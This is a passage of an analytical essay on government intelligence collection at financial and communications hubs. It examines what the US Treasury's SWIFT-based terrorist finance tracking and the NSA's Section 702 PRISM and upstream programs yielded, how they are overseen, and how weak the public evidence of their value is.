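# What governments gained by collecting intelligence at financial and communications hubs, from SWIFT tracking to Tempora, and what it implies for AI

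## What is a hub, and how can we tell what watching one is worth?

A hub is a point in a payments or communications network through which a large share of transactions or traffic must pass. SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks worldwide, is a hub. So are the fibre-optic cables between continents and the few companies that host much of the world's email. A government with access to a hub can learn about people and countries far outside its borders, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States and Britain set out to do this on a large scale. The *New York Times* reported on the SWIFT program in 2006. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), exposed the cable and email programs in 2013 by releasing the agency's documents.

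Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP), the US Treasury searches message data obtained from SWIFT. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. Under it, the NSA collects communications from targets' accounts through internet service providers (PRISM) and picks others out of the telecommunications backbone as they pass (upstream). GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, built Tempora, which taps fibre-optic cables and stores their traffic for a few days so that analysts can search it.

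How much the two governments gained is a separate question from how much they collected. What they gained also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI system that read the mail or handled the payments of a large part of the world would be in roughly the same position as these agencies.

### Why traffic concentrates

Until the 1970s banks sent each other payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), a political science article that gave this subject much of its vocabulary, describes how SWIFT began. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a private messaging system. Its competitors in Europe and America did not want to depend on a rival, so they built SWIFT together. When it carried its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it.

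Every bank that joined SWIFT made membership more useful to the next one. According to SWIFT's *Annual review 2024*, the network connected more than 11,500 institutions in 224 countries and territories in 2024 and carried an average of 53.3 million messages a day. Since 22 November 2025 its members have shared a single format for cross-border payments, ISO 20022, which accounts for over 97 percent of messages on the network according to SWIFT's *A year of shared progress* (2025). This spares banks from translating between formats and presumably makes the records easier to search for anyone with access. These figures are SWIFT's own, and they don't show how many payment instructions travel by other routes. In 1997, though, the European Commission described SWIFT's position in the market as "monopolistic".

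Internet traffic passes through hubs partly for physical reasons. Submarine cables surely carry most intercontinental data, but the figure journalists often give, over 99 percent, is poorly sourced. Mauldin (2023), in *Do Submarine Cables Account For Over 99% of Intercontinental Data Traffic?*, found one citation for it, which led back to his own employer, the cable-mapping firm TeleGeography. TeleGeography's page said only that satellites supplied 0.37 percent of American international capacity. It is harder to say whether cables come ashore at only a few places. TeleGeography (2026) counts 694 cable systems, some still planned, and 1,893 landing stations, where sea cables meet a country's own network. That is a lot of landing stations, but the count doesn't measure how traffic divides among them.

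Better evidence comes from an accident in 2008, when a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and, as Farrell and Newman recount, shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Traffic also concentrates on land, at the exchange points in major cities where networks hand data to one another. Farrell and Newman also repeat an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia. I would discount that estimate because their source is a 2016 magazine article whose headline attributes the 70 percent to all of Loudoun County, so the figure is at best a ceiling for Amazon.

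The clearest numbers are for email. Berezin found that on 18 July 2026, Google received the mail for 21.8 percent of the domains that publish mail records among the internet's top million, and Microsoft for 16.8 percent (a domain is the part of an address after the @ sign). The next named provider had 1.9 percent. The share of such domains that run their own mail server has fallen from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrower set of about 512,000 domains whose servers completed an encrypted connection in three successive tests, and Google's share of those works out to nearer 29 percent.

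Domain counts probably understate the concentration, because gmail.com counts as one domain but has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. A provider can also hold a message by serving either the sender or the recipient. As a rough estimate, if domains wrote to each other at random and in equal amounts (they don't), two companies that together served 38.6 percent of domains would hold at least one end of about 62 percent of all exchanges, since 1 − 0.614² ≈ 0.62. A provider can usually read the messages it holds, while someone who taps the cable between two servers may get only scrambled text. Park and colleagues explain that the encryption protecting a message in transit ends at each server that handles it, and that few people add a second layer that only the recipient can open. In a study they cite of one university's mail, 0.06 percent of messages had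 this second layer.

### From hubs to state power

Farrell and Newman begin by explaining that newcomers to a network tend to connect to the points that already have the most connections, because those offer the most contacts for the least effort. Over time, a few points become far better connected than the rest. Businesses create these hubs in pursuit of efficiency or market power, not for statecraft. Users then find it hard to leave, because a challenger needs both a better service and many users willing to switch at the same time.

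The second step is that the best-connected points lie mostly in rich countries, above all in the United States, whose firms led the relevant industries while the networks were forming. A state with physical access to a hub, or legal jurisdiction over its operator, can observe what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one watcher can see everyone. The state can also cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

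Besides jurisdiction, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders, and domestic norms that tolerate them. Farrell and Newman use this condition to explain why the United States acted so differently in payments and on the internet. In payments, Washington and the European Union together could both watch the network and exclude others from it, and in 2012 they forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. On the internet, Washington could require companies to hand over data but had no comparable authority to make them cut other countries off. Several administrations also thought an open internet served American interests.

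Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had earlier argued that global networks had several possible hubs and that inequalities among them would tend to shrink as newcomers filled the gaps. Over the last decade, email, at least, has fit Farrell and Newman's view better. But Farrell and Newman do not think hubs are permanent, because users stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They point to Russian interest in alternative payment systems, and to similar discussions in Europe after the United States threatened in 2018 to bring back the SWIFT restrictions on Iran.

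Their argument is stronger on access than on its value. They write that SWIFT data became a "Rosetta stone" for American counterterrorism, but they cite the 2006 newspaper report for this. The best-known line in their account of the internet comes from Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, who called collection on American networks "a home game for us". That describes the NSA's position but not what it learned. They offer the two cases as a test of plausibility, though, and did not set out to measure results.

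### Getting in, and what comes out

A government can reach the traffic at a hub by compelling the operator, by working with it as a partner, or by breaking in. SWIFT's history shows how compulsion differs from a request. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should go to the banks. After September 2001 the Treasury used subpoenas, and SWIFT, which kept a duplicate set of its records in Virginia, complied. PRISM also rests on legal compulsion.

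Upstream collection depends on telecommunications companies such as AT&T, which are usually described as the NSA's partners. According to NSA documents, the agency values AT&T partly for its ties to other phone and internet providers, so one partner can give it access to the traffic of companies that never agreed to cooperate. The line between partnership and compulsion is blurry here, because the government demanded the cooperation. Farrell and Newman describe a clearer case, in which the NSA broke in and tapped the flows Google used to reconcile its data between countries, without the company's knowledge or consent.

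The route an agency uses to get the data affects who can testify about it later. A company under a subpoena knows what it handed over, and there are records. A partner also knows, but may have reasons to keep quiet. If an agency secretly taps a company's links, the company doesn't know, and the public will learn of the tapping only from a leak, if at all.

The data collected at a hub is either content or metadata. Content is the message itself, and metadata is the record of who sent it to whom, when and how. In an email, the text is content, while the addresses and sending time are metadata. Payment messages blur the distinction because their content is mostly who is paying whom, how much and when.

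Agencies find what they want in this material with selectors and queries. A selector is an identifier, such as an email address or phone number, used to pick out communications. A query is a search of data the agency has already collected. The same address can be used for both, so readers of official statistics need to check whether a figure refers to selectors or queries. An agency may collect on few targets and still run a great many queries on the data it stores.

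### Four measures of yield

Yield is the useful intelligence that a program produced. The volume of data collected is the most common substitute for it and the least informative. Operators publish some volume figures, as SWIFT does for its traffic, agencies release others, and leaked documents fill some of the gaps. All of these figures measure how much data was available or stored, which is not yield, since an agency can double its intake and learn nothing new.

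A better measure is the share of an agency's intelligence reports that draw on the program, since it at least shows that an analyst thought the material worth writing down. But the agency decides what qualifies as a report and as drawing on a source, and a report that takes one minor detail from an intercepted email counts as much as one that rests on it entirely. Outsiders get such figures from officials or leaked internal papers, and only reviewers who can read the reports can tell whether the material mattered.

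Another measure is the number of cases helped, meaning investigations in which the program supplied something that investigators used. TFTP officials, however, count leads, and a lead is a search result passed to an investigator, not a solved case. Case counts are easier to check than report shares because reviewers can compare the claims with the files, and if a case reaches trial, court records show what the prosecution relied on. But prosecutors may prefer to keep an intelligence source out of court, so a program's absence from the trial record proves little.

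A program's counterfactual value is what it contributed that other sources would not have supplied in time. Suppose officials credit a program with helping in 50 cases, but a reviewer finds that in 40 of them an informant or an ordinary phone tap had already produced the same name. The program's counterfactual value can only lie in the other 10. For those, the reviewer still has to ask whether another source would have produced the name a week later, and whether a week would have mattered. Nobody can judge this without the other sources' files as well as the program's, which rules out the public, the courts and most journalists. Officials can claim that a program had counterfactual value, but they have a budget and a legal power to defend.

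Reviewers are not always disinterested either. In 2017, after a joint review with the United States, the European Commission judged the TFTP to be "an important and efficient instrument" against terrorism. That may well be right, but the Commission was reviewing a program that benefited the EU. Farrell and Newman report that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of it so long as Washington shared the resulting intelligence. Leaked documents were written by people who did not expect the public to read them, though an internal slide may still be meant to win over colleagues.

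### Yield and leverage

A program can have a high yield without giving its owner leverage, which is the ability to use what one has learned to change what another party does. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a *bargaining* advantage over others. Watching a hub does not always provide that advantage. If the Treasury traces a payment and the police arrest the sender, the program has yielded something, but no government has changed its policy. A diplomat who reads the other side's instructions before a meeting and uses them to hold out for better terms has gained leverage.

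Farrell and Newman expect this second kind of gain, since they list negotiation among the uses of what a state learns at a hub. Demonstrating it would require naming a party that changed course and the intercepted information that caused the change. The effects of exclusion are much easier to document. After SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks in 2012, Iran's foreign minister made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and that pressure did not require anyone to read Iranian payment messages.

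## What did the US Treasury get from SWIFT's payment messages, and how?

The Treasury mostly got names, addresses and account numbers, attached to payments involving people it or an ally already suspected of links to terrorism. Between August 2010 and November 2021 it sent European authorities more than 150,000 such records. It is much harder to establish how many of them changed the course of an investigation, because nearly all the public evidence comes from the Treasury and from EU bodies that receive the results.

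### From a payment message to a lead

According to the European Commission's *Joint Report from the Commission and the U.S. Treasury Department* (2013), a SWIFT payment message may contain the account numbers, names and addresses of the payer and payee, the banks' identification codes, the amount and the date, and sometimes email addresses and phone numbers. The Treasury explained for the Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) that a few messages also carry a bill of lading, a document that describes a shipment.

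Investigators value this material for its accuracy. Someone sending money abroad may lie to the bank about the reason, but has to give the correct account or the money won't arrive. Names are less reliable, because a suspect can use someone else's account. In an Irish investigation of al-Qaeda fundraising, for example, the suspects moved money through relatives' accounts.

From late 2001 the Treasury obtained the messages with administrative subpoenas, which are orders an agency can issue without going to a judge. In its requests it specifies types of message and parts of the world rather than named suspects, and SWIFT hands over everything that fits. At the 2022 review, the Treasury was taking 17 percent of SWIFT's message types. Under its agreement with the EU, it has taken no messages from the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro transfers within Europe.

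The Treasury keeps secret the number of messages it collects. It says detailed figures, combined with other public information, would reveal which message types and regions it watches, and terrorists would switch to others. Outsiders can count the searches and the results, but without the total they can't work out what fraction of the collected messages anyone needed.

The messages go into a database with no link to any other government system. Analysts can search only for a particular subject, and only if they already have evidence that links the subject to terrorism or its financing. They may not trawl the database for suspicious patterns. The software will not run a search until the analyst has typed in that evidence, and it aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 results.

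Overseers then check the search. SWIFT employs most of them, and the European Commission appoints another. They can watch searches as they happen or review the logs afterwards, demand more justification, and block searches they think are too broad. According to the European Commission, they check every search within one working day, and the Treasury doesn't pass on any results until they have finished. Analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021, or about 40 per working day, so a handful of overseers could plausibly have read them all.

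### One search, followed through

A search on a known account can lead to a new name. Suppose a Belgian court convicts a man in Antwerp of recruiting fighters for Islamic State, and the police have his account number. They send it to the Treasury through Europol, the EU's police agency. An analyst enters the number and cites the conviction as her evidence. The search returns twenty messages. She looks at each for a few seconds and closes the sixteen that look like holiday bookings and family matters. The other four are payments of €900 each to a woman in Gaziantep, in southern Turkey, whose name is not in the police file. The messages give the woman's bank, account number and address.

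The analyst summarizes each of the four payments, and each summary counts as one lead. The Belgian police therefore have four leads and one new name.

The analyst now wants to search for the woman, which needs its own justification. Four payments from a convicted recruiter would probably be enough. The second search shows that eleven other people, in Lyon, Malmö and Düsseldorf, have sent her 30 payments in total. The analyst could then search for each of the eleven, but the overseers might well object, because someone who sends money to a woman the recruiter paid may only be paying rent. In the three years to November 2021, about half the searches that overseers stopped or blocked had a subject too far removed from any link to terrorism. Most of the others had overbroad search terms, misspelled names or account numbers with two digits swapped.

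The police end up with 34 leads and twelve new names, but no proof against anyone. They would also miss any transfer from Lyon to Antwerp, since that is a euro payment inside Europe. Authorities may use TFTP information only to guide an investigation, so to have evidence for court, the police must obtain the records again from the banks with ordinary legal orders. The Treasury hands over its leads on paper, and European authorities have asked for a digital format.

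The Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them unless someone has opened them. Keeping them that long is useful because a person who becomes a suspect today may have paid an important contact four years ago. Software has done the deleting since January 2018. The latest review lists one error, a batch from spring 2015 that the Treasury accidentally kept when it moved its storage. The Treasury found the batch in September 2020, in a place where analysts could not search it, and deleted it a week later while auditors watched.

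Messages that an analyst has opened, even for a few seconds, fall under a looser rule. The Treasury may keep them for as long as an investigation needs them, and the EU's reviewers received no assurance that it ever deletes the ones nobody used. In the invented case, those would be the sixteen messages about holidays and family. The Treasury said it was building software to return such messages to the pool that it empties after five years.

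### From subpoenas to an agreement with Europe

In its first years the program relied only on American law. Because SWIFT kept duplicate records in Virginia, the Treasury could use a US subpoena to get records of a payment from Lisbon to Vienna as easily as one from New York. European privacy authorities objected after the *New York Times* made the program public in June 2006, and SWIFT redesigned its network. On 1 January 2010 it split its processing into European and American zones, which put messages held in the European zone beyond the reach of US subpoenas.

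The EU and the United States negotiated an interim agreement to restore the supply, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010. Parliament approved a revised version on 8 July, and it took effect on 1 August. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* reports that Parliament's main condition was that Europol be able to block transfers. Each month the Treasury now sends Europol a copy of its request with supporting documents, and SWIFT releases the data only after Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible.

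Europe also benefited, because the Treasury must pass on information it finds that concerns an EU member state, and European police can ask the Treasury to run searches.

Europol is poorly placed to check American requests because it also benefits from the searches, receiving almost half of all the leads they produce. It has never found that a request broke the rules, and in the three years to November 2021 it took two days on average to approve one. This record doesn't show whether the requests were all sound or Europol approved them regardless.

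Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, then its data protection watchdog, inspected the first months of requests and concluded in 2011 that they were too general for Europol to judge whether the Treasury needed the data. Consistent with this, the Treasury told reviewers that the early requests contained little personal data beyond the names of two al-Qaeda leaders, and that it named more people and threats in later requests after Europol commented. Between 2018 and 2021 the requests averaged 136 pages.

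The Treasury also trims its requests. After one annual evaluation, it recommended dropping two message types and three jurisdictions that had yielded little, and adding three other jurisdictions because of violent racist extremism. So the check seems to have improved the requests, although the EU's data protection supervisor, who inspected Europol in 2019, still wanted month-to-month changes to be easier to see.

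European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of privacy groups, had a more basic objection, which better paperwork can't resolve. Data on people whom nobody suspects go to the United States in bulk and are narrowed only afterwards, when an analyst searches them. The Treasury and the Commission reply that analysts see only a small part of the data, and that nobody looks at the payments of people who do not turn up in a search. Both sides describe the system accurately, but they disagree over whether the intrusion happens when a government takes the records or when an official reads them. In 2013, after reports that the NSA was reaching SWIFT data by other routes, the Commission consulted the Treasury and received assurances that the United States was complying with the agreement.

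### Counting leads

The European Commission and the Treasury have jointly reviewed the agreement six times. The reviews give the number of searches European authorities requested and, for the later periods, the number of leads they received in return.

| Period under review | Months | European requests | Requests per month | Leads sent in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 – Jan 2011 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 | – |
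| Feb 2011 – Sep 2012 | 20 | 94 | 4.7 | – |
| Oct 2012 – Feb 2014 | 17 | 70 | 4.1 | – |
| Mar 2014 – Dec 2015 | 22 | 192 | 8.7 | 8,998 |
| Jan 2016 – Nov 2018 | 35 | 402 | 11.5 | 70,439 |
| Dec 2018 – Nov 2021 | 36 | 508 | 14.1 | 47,845 |

The Commission publicised a slightly higher total of 70,991 leads for 2016 to 2018, and European Sources Online (2019) says the number "soared" from 8,998. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* gives a figure of more than 58,000 for the next three years. That total combines 47,845 leads sent in reply to requests with 10,884 that the Treasury sent unprompted.

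Changes in these totals don't measure changes in usefulness, because each lead is a single transaction. One report to Europol contained 507 leads, and a suspect who paid the same landlord abroad every month for four years could generate 48. Between the 2014–15 period and the one that followed, European requests roughly doubled while leads rose almost eightfold, so most of the increase came from more transactions per request. Police may have been asking about larger networks, at a time when many Europeans were travelling to fight in Syria, or analysts may have been sending fuller account histories. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

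The number of requests is a better guide to usefulness, because a police force that found the answers useless would presumably stop asking. Requests grew from two or three a month to fourteen over the decade. But asking takes the police little effort, and Europol ran campaigns to encourage it and made 52 of the last 508 requests itself. Within the last period, requests fell by almost half, from 205 in 2019 to 177 in 2020 and 103 in the first eleven months of 2021, by Europol's count. The reports that the Treasury sent through Europol unprompted fell faster, from 48 to 11 and then 7 over the same periods. The pandemic, which kept Treasury staff at home, must explain some of the decline, and a quieter period for terrorism in Europe may explain some too.

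Many requests also produced no leads. Of the 508, the Treasury could not process 44 because they lacked enough evidence of a link to terrorism. The other 464 produced leads in 262 cases and nothing in 202. The Treasury points out that an empty result can be informative, since the suspect may be avoiding banks. The suspect may also be using a cousin's account, or making only euro payments within Europe.

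Europol's tables also put the total number of leads that the Treasury had sent unprompted since 2010 at 21,403, but the subset that concerned foreign fighters at 21,615, which is larger than the total. Either at least one of the numbers is wrong or they count different things.

### What the leads did

In 2013 the European Commission and the Treasury listed sixteen attacks, plots and threats that officials had used the TFTP to investigate, from the Bali bombings of 2002 to the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Eleven were attacks that had been carried out. In those cases the payment data could help police find accomplices and backers, but it had not prevented the attack. The list does not show whether the TFTP uncovered the other five.

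The later cases follow the same pattern. In 2019 the Commission credited leads with contributing to investigations into the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku, all from 2017. The Stockholm attacker used a stolen lorry, the Barcelona attacker a rented van and the Turku attacker knives. None of this took much money, so bank records could tell investigators about the attackers' contacts and not much about how they had paid for the attack. After the Vienna shooting the Treasury supplied 237 leads on the gunman, Kujtim Fejzulai. (The Commission's document dates the shooting to February 2021 in one place and to 11 February 2020 in another. It happened on 2 November 2020, and somebody seems to have read 2/11 the American way.)

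The best-known plot on the 2013 list is the 2011 plan to assassinate the Saudi ambassador in Washington. Investigators used the TFTP to identify a $100,000 payment from a foreign bank to the American account of the man whom the plotter, Manssor Arbabsiar, had recruited as the killer. That man was an informant for the US Drug Enforcement Administration, so the government already knew about the plot and was expecting the money. The TFTP could still help to show where the money came from, which mattered because the trail led towards Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but this was a much smaller contribution than finding the plot would have been.

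In other cases the program seems to have supplied information that was hard to get otherwise. In 2010 an EU country lost track of a person it suspected of a terrorist offence. A TFTP search showed that the suspect had opened a new account in a Middle Eastern country, and police then confirmed the new address and concentrated their efforts there. Police would ordinarily have asked the foreign government for legal assistance, but investigators told the Commission that such requests were sometimes not answered promptly.

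The same investigators described how they located people who had not changed banks. A suspect who pays for household repairs in a new city has probably moved there. If the suspect is careful, the purchases of close associates may reveal the location. An account that suddenly stops being used can mean its owner has left the country.

Payment data also helps when donors are scattered. After 2012, a fundraiser in the Middle East collected more than €1.4 million from donors in at least 20 countries for the al-Nusrah Front, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria. A Swedish investigator with Swedish bank records would have seen only a Swede sending money abroad. Few organisations apart from SWIFT and the man's own bank could see that donors in 20 countries were paying the same person. Access to a hub therefore gives a state information that it can't get from any one country's banks, as we would expect from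 Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

The case for the program is also strong when the money itself is the target. Between 2001 and 2006, Iran's Bank Saderat moved $50 million from Iran's central bank through its London subsidiary to Beirut, for the benefit of Hizballah front organisations. The Commission and the Treasury call TFTP information "crucial" to tracking such transfers. The claim is credible because the payment messages are a record of the offence.

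In the three years to November 2021, TFTP data informed six Treasury decisions to add people or organisations to its list of sanctioned terrorists. The same Treasury office runs the sanctions and requests the data, so it can act on what it finds without a court or a foreign police force. This also means that the Treasury is the only source for the claim that the data informed these decisions.

The 2022 review describes thirteen European cases from 2019 to 2021. Irish police detained or arrested 11 people in the al-Qaeda fundraising case. A French operation against people who bought prepaid coupons in tobacco shops and converted them into cryptocurrency for al-Qaeda led to 29 arrests. An Italian investigation of smuggled Libyan oil led to more than ten arrests. Hungary convicted two members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. About half of the thirteen investigations were still running when the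 Treasury described them.

That comes to at least 50 arrests in three years. *ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's latest counter-terrorism agenda, reports more than 2,000 arrests for terrorist offences in the EU over a partly overlapping five-year period, or about 400 a year. The named cases would then account for roughly 4 percent of arrests. The TFTP's reach must be wider, because the Treasury published only the examples it could and showed reviewers ten others in secret. But 4 percent may also overstate the programme's effect, since the Treasury claims only that the data assisted in these cases or that investigators used it. In the French case, the prepaid coupons and the cryptocurrency would mostly have passed outside SWIFT.

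### How good is the evidence?

Nobody has tracked what became of the leads. The Treasury told the reviewers that it "does not and could not track" where authorities had used them to gather evidence for court. Member states seldom report back. Of the 262 answers that contained leads in the three years to November 2021, Europol relayed feedback that 15 had significantly helped an investigation. The other 247 may have been useless, or the police may have been too busy to send feedback. The European Commission asked member states for more feedback in 2019 and again in 2022.

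The obstacle was worse before the agreement, because the United States generally gave TFTP information to foreign police without telling them where it came from. A European detective could not have credited the program for a useful name or complained to it about a useless one. This makes the 2013 joint report's figure of over 2,100 reports to European authorities since 2001 hard to interpret, though it does show that the Treasury shared a lot.

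The reviewers depend on the Treasury and Europol for most of what they know. The EU team in 2022 had two members from the Commission and two data protection specialists. They read the Treasury's written answers, heard classified presentations and signed non-disclosure agreements that carried criminal or civil penalties. They also met SWIFT's representatives and the overseers, who gave them some information independently of the Treasury. They had no mandate to judge the agreement politically, and the Treasury read their report before publication to remove secrets.

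They checked a random sample of only 20 of the 29,807 searches and found no breach of the rules. If one search in seven had been improper, a sample of that size would still have shown no breaches about 5 percent of the time. The overseers' review of every search is better assurance against misuse. They stopped or blocked 114 searches in three years, or 0.38 percent. However, their job is to check whether a search was allowed, not whether it was useful.

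The closest thing to an independent assessment of the program's value comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency that reviews counter-terrorism programs. After the board completed its review of the TFTP in November 2020, its chairman said the program was "thoughtfully designed, provides significant value for counter-terrorism, and appropriately protects individual privacy". The board had seen internal documents and questioned officials, and it had no stake in the Treasury's budget. But the chairman's one-line judgement of the program's value included no evidence that outsiders could check. The board's four recommendations included consolidated written guidance for users, which suggests that analysts still had no unified manual after nineteen years.

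Defenders of the program have a fair reply to much of this. Police can't publish the details of live investigations, and trial records won't mention the TFTP because its leads can't be used in court, a rule that protects defendants as well as sources. For the 2013 report, American officials also interviewed investigators at several US agencies and analysed over 1,000 TFTP reports. The investigators agreed that the program was valuable, and several said it had let them make connections they would not have seen in other sources. They were the people best placed to judge what the program added, though they were speaking to a team from the government that ran it.

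The cases suggest that the TFTP was most useful when the money itself was the target, when donors were spread over many countries, or when a foreign government would not answer questions. It was probably much less useful after cheap attacks by people the police had already identified. The lead counts provide little evidence either way.

### Two interruptions

The flow of data has partly stopped twice. These interruptions ought to be the closest thing available to an experiment on how much difference the messages made, because if they were irreplaceable, investigations should have gone worse without them.

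From 1 January to 1 August 2010 the Treasury received no new messages from SWIFT's European zone. No comparison of investigations before, during and after those seven months appears to be public. Even a careful one would have had trouble measuring the effect, because the Treasury still had the messages it had collected through 2009 and could still subpoena what SWIFT stored in the United States. An analyst could have searched a suspect's past as before, and would have missed only recent payments that SWIFT held in Europe.

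One attack on the 2013 list, the July 2010 bombing of crowds watching a World Cup match in Kampala, falls inside the gap. It doesn't show whether the TFTP worked without the European data, because the Commission and the Treasury don't say when the searches took place or which zone held the payments. The searches could have come after the supply resumed in August. An absence of failures during the gap wouldn't settle the matter either, because seven months is a short time in which to notice that a previously unknown contact was missing from the data.

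The gap does show how much American officials valued the data. To get it back, they let a European police agency vet their requests, agreed to run searches for other governments and accepted an overseer chosen by the European Commission. They could still have been wrong about its value, and an official who has told Congress that a program is vital will find it hard to let it lapse.

The pandemic caused the second interruption. The Treasury sent Europol no monthly request in April, May or July 2020. While staff had to work from home, they ran 54 percent fewer searches than in 2019. They still answered 48 European requests between March and May with 3,572 leads, or about 74 per request, compared with an average of 103 over the three years.

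Neither side reported an investigation that suffered, which may mean that many routine searches can wait or be skipped without much loss. However, the EU's questionnaire asked how the pandemic had affected safeguards and the number of leads, not whether any case had gone cold, and police forces would rarely know they had missed a lead.

### Where the agreement stands

The two sides agreed to hold the next joint review at the beginning of 2024, but it is unclear whether they did. The agreement had an initial term of five years and now renews each year unless one side gives notice.

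US oversight has weakened in the meantime. In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, Travis LeBlanc, a former member of the privacy board, discussed how it had shrunk to one member. The board needs three members to do business, and a lone member can only issue statements in her own name.

The EU wants its own system to track terrorist financing. In its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), which set out plans for internal security, the European Commission promised to study whether an EU-wide system was feasible. By February 2026 it had proposed an EU Financial Data Retrieval System, according to eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda*. This is some evidence that European officials think payment tracking works, after fifteen years of receiving the results of US tracking. If the EU builds the system, European police will also be able to check how often leads from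 Washington contain names they could not have found themselves.

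## How do PRISM and upstream collection work?

Under Section 702 the government picks its targets before it collects anything, whereas the Treasury takes SWIFT messages in batches and searches them for suspects afterwards. NSA analysts choose a foreigner abroad, find an email address or phone number the person uses, and collect the communications sent to and from it. PRISM and upstream both choose targets this way, but they differ in where the NSA gets the messages.

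Two official documents describe the current process. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) comes from the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which had too few members left to vote on the report. An invented case makes the steps easier to follow.

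### Choosing the address

Suppose a broker in Istanbul is trying to buy valves for a uranium enrichment plant, and an informant gives the CIA his email address. By then, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which sits in secret, has already reviewed the kinds of foreign intelligence the government wants, along with the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence describe these kinds of intelligence in certifications they send the court each year. The current certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The judges don't approve individual targets such as the broker.

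The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it turned down the first version of the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not make clear that intelligence about an American has to be necessary to protect the country, not merely related to protecting it. The judges expected drug collection to bring in a lot of material that would fail this test. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them on 9 April.

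The CIA nominates the broker's address, and an NSA analyst decides whether to target it. The analyst must explain in writing why the user is probably not an American, is probably outside the United States, and probably has, sends or receives intelligence in an approved category. Justice Department lawyers later review every targeting decision. The user need not be suspected of a crime, so a foreign diplomat who has broken no law could qualify as easily as the broker.

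According to PCLOB, the NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82 percent of the time in every half-year from June 2021 to November 2024. That rate compares known mistakes with the average number of selectors under collection, so an agency with 300,000 selectors could make 540 mistakes in six months and still reach 99.82 percent. Mistakes include late paperwork but not targeting someone who turns out to know nothing useful, provided the analyst had good reason to expect otherwise, so the rate does not measure how much useful intelligence the NSA collected.

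### PRISM takes messages from the company

If the broker has an account with an American email company, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the company a written directive requiring it to help. The government supplies the selector, and the company hands over the account's messages.

PRISM is narrower than many people first understood. In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published NSA slides, one of which described collection "directly from the servers" of nine American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. This suggested that analysts could search the companies' systems whenever they liked. The companies denied giving the government such access, and the official reviews since then support them on this point. The slide was not exactly false, since the data did come from the companies. The NSA also secretly tapped the links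 between Google's data centres, but that was a separate operation, and the denials could not have covered it because Google didn't know about it.

A company can also challenge a directive. In 2022 the FISC sided with a provider that argued it fell outside the law's definition of an "electronic communication service provider", and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but made exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

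Read literally, the new wording could cover a firm that repairs office routers. The Justice Department promised Congress that it would use the wording only for the type of company in the 2022 case and report on its use every six months. It has told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. But the limit is in the department's letters, not the statute, so a later Attorney General could abandon it without a change in the law.

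### Americans at the other end

Suppose the broker writes to a valve manufacturer in Ohio. The NSA isn't allowed to target the manufacturer, but it gets every message between the two because it collects all the broker's mail. This is called incidental collection. The NSA doesn't get the manufacturer's messages to anyone else, so PCLOB's members unanimously agreed in 2014 that the program would be a poor tool for monitoring American political activists.

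These messages are often the ones the government most wants, although "incidental" suggests that it collects them by accident. A federal appeals court wrote in 2019 that communications between terrorists abroad and people in the United States were at least as important to monitor as those among terrorists abroad. Three appeals courts have held that the government doesn't need a warrant to collect these messages.

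The government publishes no estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects this way. A different surveillance power, which covers only metadata, gives some idea of how many contacts one target can have. According to ODNI, the government used it against a single foreign target in 2025 and collected about 19,484 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, belonging to the target or to those in contact with it. The target may well have been an organisation, so a valve broker would presumably have far fewer contacts.

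### Upstream takes messages in transit

If the broker uses a Turkish email service with no American operations, a directive to an American email company is useless. But his messages to Ohio still cross American networks. Telecommunications companies under a directive give the government access to the internet backbone, where equipment picks out traffic containing his address.

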